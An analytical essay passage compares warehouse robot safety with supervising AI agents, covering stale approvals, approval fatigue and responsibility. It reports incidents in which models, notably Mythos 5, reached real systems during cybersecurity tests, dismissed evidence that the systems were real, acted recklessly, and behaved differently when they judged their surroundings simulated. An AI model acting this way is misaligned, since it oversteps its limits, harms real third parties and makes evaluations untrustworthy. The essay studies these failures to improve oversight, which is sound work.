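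This is a good counterpart to a robot's controlled halt, but it only works if the agent's work can be undone. Nobody can unsend an email, and a bank transfer may be difficult to reverse. In such cases, EffectMatch can only record that the result is wrong or uncertain and hold back the steps that depend on it. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide in advance what "stop" means for each kind of task. An agent deleting files should stop at once, while one paying invoices might finish and record the current payment before stopping.

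### An approval that arrives after the plan has gone out of date

Suppose a warehouse manager asks an agent to spend at most $8,000 on 20 tablets for seasonal workers who start on Friday. At 10 a.m. on Monday, the agent finds a vendor offering them at $380 each with delivery on Thursday. It plans to order the tablets and then cancel a backup rental. Company rules require a person to approve any new vendor, so the agent pauses and asks, "May I buy from this vendor?"

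The approver checks the vendor's registration and says yes at 4 p.m. By then, the price has gone up, delivery has slipped to the following Monday, and a colleague has found six spare tablets in a storeroom. If the agent continues from where it stopped, it will spend $8,400 on 20 tablets, cancel the rental, and leave the new workers with six tablets on Friday. The approver answered the question correctly, but the answer also let the agent resume a plan that no longer made sense. The forklift in the 2015 death likewise resumed its task as soon as someone cleared the one thing blocking it.

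The approver needed to see something like this:

| | At the pause, 10 a.m. | At the answer, 4 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | New, awaiting approval | New, registration valid |
| Tablets needed | 20 | 14 |
| Price | $380 each, $7,600 in all | $420 each, $8,400 for 20 |
| Spending limit | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Delivery | Thursday | Next Monday |
| Done so far | Nothing | Nothing |
| What a "yes" releases | Order 20, then cancel the rental | Order 20, then cancel the rental |
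| Hard to undo | Canceling the rental | Canceling the rental |

The right-hand column matters most, so the software has to refresh it when the approver opens the request and again just before the agent acts. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), which describes an agent for scientific work, offers a useful format for the question, with a set of choices, a recommendation and the facts that support it. Here the choices might be to order 14 tablets and keep the rental until Monday, look for a faster vendor, or cancel the purchase.

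After the approval, the agent should return to planning, with the original goal, the approved vendor and a fresh reading of everything else. It should not return to the saved purchase step. A safe sequence would be:

1. Record the approval as an answer to one question, with an expiry time.
2. Check the price, stock, delivery date, number needed and vendor's status again, and confirm which earlier steps really took effect.
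3. If the plan still meets the goal and the limits, use the approval once and place the order.
4. If it doesn't, discard the remaining steps, make a new plan and show the approver what has changed.
5. Confirm the order and its delivery date before canceling the rental. If the vendor's reply is lost, look up the order before trying again.

Some systems resume from the saved step. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the software stores the whole action and later continues from exactly where it stopped, so the details can't change. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for one order and place another. But the stored order should limit what the agent may buy without requiring it to buy anything.

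*Faramesh* (2026) comes closer to the sequence above. In its design, a person's approval only updates the system's information, and the software then evaluates the action again. *Right to History* also sends an approved action back through its checks, because the agent's permissions may have changed during the wait. But permission checks alone would miss the late delivery. Zhang and colleagues tie each approval to the current state of the task and a version of the plan. Each approval also has an expiry time and can be used only once. In their example, an approval to pay an invoice becomes invalid if the company blocks the vendor before the payment goes out.

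The same problem arises within seconds when no person is involved. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents and found that they commonly acted on pages that had changed since they planned the action. A price could rise, for example, while the "buy" button stayed where it was. Their fix checks the page immediately before the action, and if something relevant has changed, it cancels the action and tells the user. This shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

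Other safeguards have had less success. An earlier set, from *Mind the Gap* (2025), cut the share of runs with this kind of flaw only from 12 to 8 percent, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

Rechecking everything can also cause nuisance stops. If a one-cent price change triggers a new question, the approver will soon stop reading the questions. It is better to approve conditions, such as a total below $8,000 and delivery by Friday, and let the agent act within them. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a specification for purchases by agents, a user can either authorize an exact cart or sign an "intent mandate" with conditions for buying while the user is away, according to the protocol's overview.

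Those conditions have to cover what the buyer cares about. A sample mandate in AP2's documentation is for "some cool red shoes in my size." It requires that the shoes be refundable and sets an expiry time, but includes no maximum price.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the figures a company would need to decide how many people should be available to answer agents' questions. In late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

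Claude offered the user a choice between approaches in about 35 percent of its stops, asked for missing passwords or access in 12 percent, and sought approval before an action in 11 percent. People most often interrupted Claude to add missing technical context or correct it (32 percent), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). The percentages are approximate because Claude sorted these reasons.

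Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for those with around 750. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns instead of 5. (A turn is the agent's work until it stops or the user interrupts.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the data don't show whether people interrupted in time to prevent harm.

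The fan-out formula shows why warehouse staffing ratios don't transfer directly to AI agents. The median agent turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a person who needs 30 seconds to read the result and reply can run 2.5 agents. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026. At 30 seconds per reply, one person could run 91 agents on 45-minute turns, but nobody can check that much work in 30 seconds. If checking takes 15 minutes, the number falls to four. A robot that has driven for two hours without trouble leaves little to review, whereas an agent usually produces more to check the longer it works alone.

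The reviewer may also be unable to judge an agent's work, whereas a floor monitor can see whether the plastic wrap is gone. In a survey of 203 developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 51 percent said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce.

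In the earlier queue example, too few operators left robots standing idle, which a manager would notice. An overloaded approver can hide the shortage by approving requests without reading them. Sixty requests an hour take 90 minutes at 90 seconds each, but only five minutes at five seconds each, so no queue builds up.

Newer data suggest that many people do this. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 percent of the time. They caught about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's 89 percent was measured on the same commands.

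This experiment supports a product decision that Anthropic had an interest in making. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The comparison doesn't show how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. Still, the decline over a session is a serious warning for any system that relies on frequent prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of five commercial agents, found that they relied heavily on such prompts.

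People who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions too readily. In the survey, 61 percent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely than others to approve actions this way. Telling staff about past accidents may therefore do little by itself to prevent careless approvals.

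Asking fewer, larger questions, such as whether to approve a whole plan, looks more promising. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. A rejected plan may only mean that the user preferred another approach, but the user had probably read it. Managers can also stage a dangerous request from time to time, as Anthropic did with its testers, and decide how many reviewers they need based on how many staged requests get caught.

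Staffing for the average load won't provide enough supervisors when many agents make the same mistake at once. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four separate runs all mistook the same real company for the target. A bad map can stop every robot in a building, but a flaw in a widely used model can affect thousands of organizations on the same day. Those organizations then need a way to suspend every agent that uses the model, and a plan for doing the work without those agents.

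### Responsibility for an agent

In the four incidents, an outside partner built the tests, while Anthropic made the models and ran them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave the first account in July, before the company found the fourth case. Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models. In September it said this description had been too generous, because the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

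Both explanations can be true. The partner's environment should have been closed, and the models should have stopped when it wasn't. Similarly, under the R15.08 standard, a maker can't excuse an unsafe robot by saying the integrator should have put up a fence. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual hacking safeguards. It is too early to know whether this prevents further incidents.

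The AP2 specification for payments divides duties more completely. It defines the roles in a purchase and what each party has to verify, and it makes signed mandates and receipts available as evidence in a dispute. In the tablet example, those records could show whether the buyer had authorized the higher price. But a specification can't show how well the parties carry out their duties, or who pays for a mistaken purchase when every signature is valid.

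For most agents, the roles are much less distinct than in a warehouse. A developer may connect an agent to a database, write its permission rules and approve its actions in one afternoon, which makes that person both integrator and user. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20 percent of developers reported logging or auditing agents' actions. Without a log, it may be impossible to tell after a failure whether the model, the setup or the approver was at fault.

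The maker can also change the agent after delivery. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. It kept any default that a user or administrator had set, and promised to email enterprise administrators before switching their organizations. A warehouse with a change-management procedure would review such a change before it took effect, but a small firm that uses an agent may have nobody assigned to do so.

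### Agents that treat real surroundings as a test

A laser scanner stops a robot for a test dummy just as it does for a person, but Mythos 5 explained away signs that it had reached real systems. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79 percent of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for only about 1 percent of its actions.

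Partial evidence made little difference to what the model did. It backed away from the real PyPI only when a line in its data explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of replays. An operator who relies on an agent to work out whether its environment is live or simulated should therefore tell it plainly, and repeat this close to each risky action.

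The problem also weakens the evidence from tests. In simulated versions of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better in a real system, or they might mistake it for another simulation. Staging a fault is a good way to check a robot or an approver, but it reveals less about a model that responds differently when it concludes it is in a simulation.

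### The case against the comparison

Warehouse practices are most likely to carry over to agents that use a fixed set of tools inside one company's systems, supervised by people who know the work. Warehouses are unusually orderly, and the standards for mobile robots assume trained people. An agent on the open web reads pages that anyone can write, and the person approving its actions may be new to using it. The practices therefore offer much less guidance for a personal agent with access to someone's email, bank account and browser.

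In Anthropic's usage study, about 80 percent of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent looked irreversible, but that is about 8,000 of the nearly one million actions in the sample. Claude estimated these percentages from limited information. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where it is often possible to restore an earlier version, so the proportion of irreversible actions could rise as agents take on more work in finance or medicine.

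Another objection, drawn from the warehouse evidence on pace, is that supervision can keep work moving while harm shifts elsewhere. In the study by Burtch and colleagues, severe injuries fell but minor ones rose. With agents, some of the burden may shift to the people who check the work. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes, which someone has to review. In the developer survey, 83 percent said agents had reduced their workload, but 63 percent found at least half of the listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. Those who found supervision more demanding also tended to report less satisfaction with their work, though the survey can't show which caused the other. A company that counts only finished tasks would miss this burden.

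Pressure for output can also influence how a company trains a model. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one on tasks where a legitimate obstacle made success impossible and only accepting failure was rewarded. The other version's training left out those tasks and penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it even though it did slightly worse in safety tests. The company now considers removing those tasks a mistake and says their removal probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behavior.
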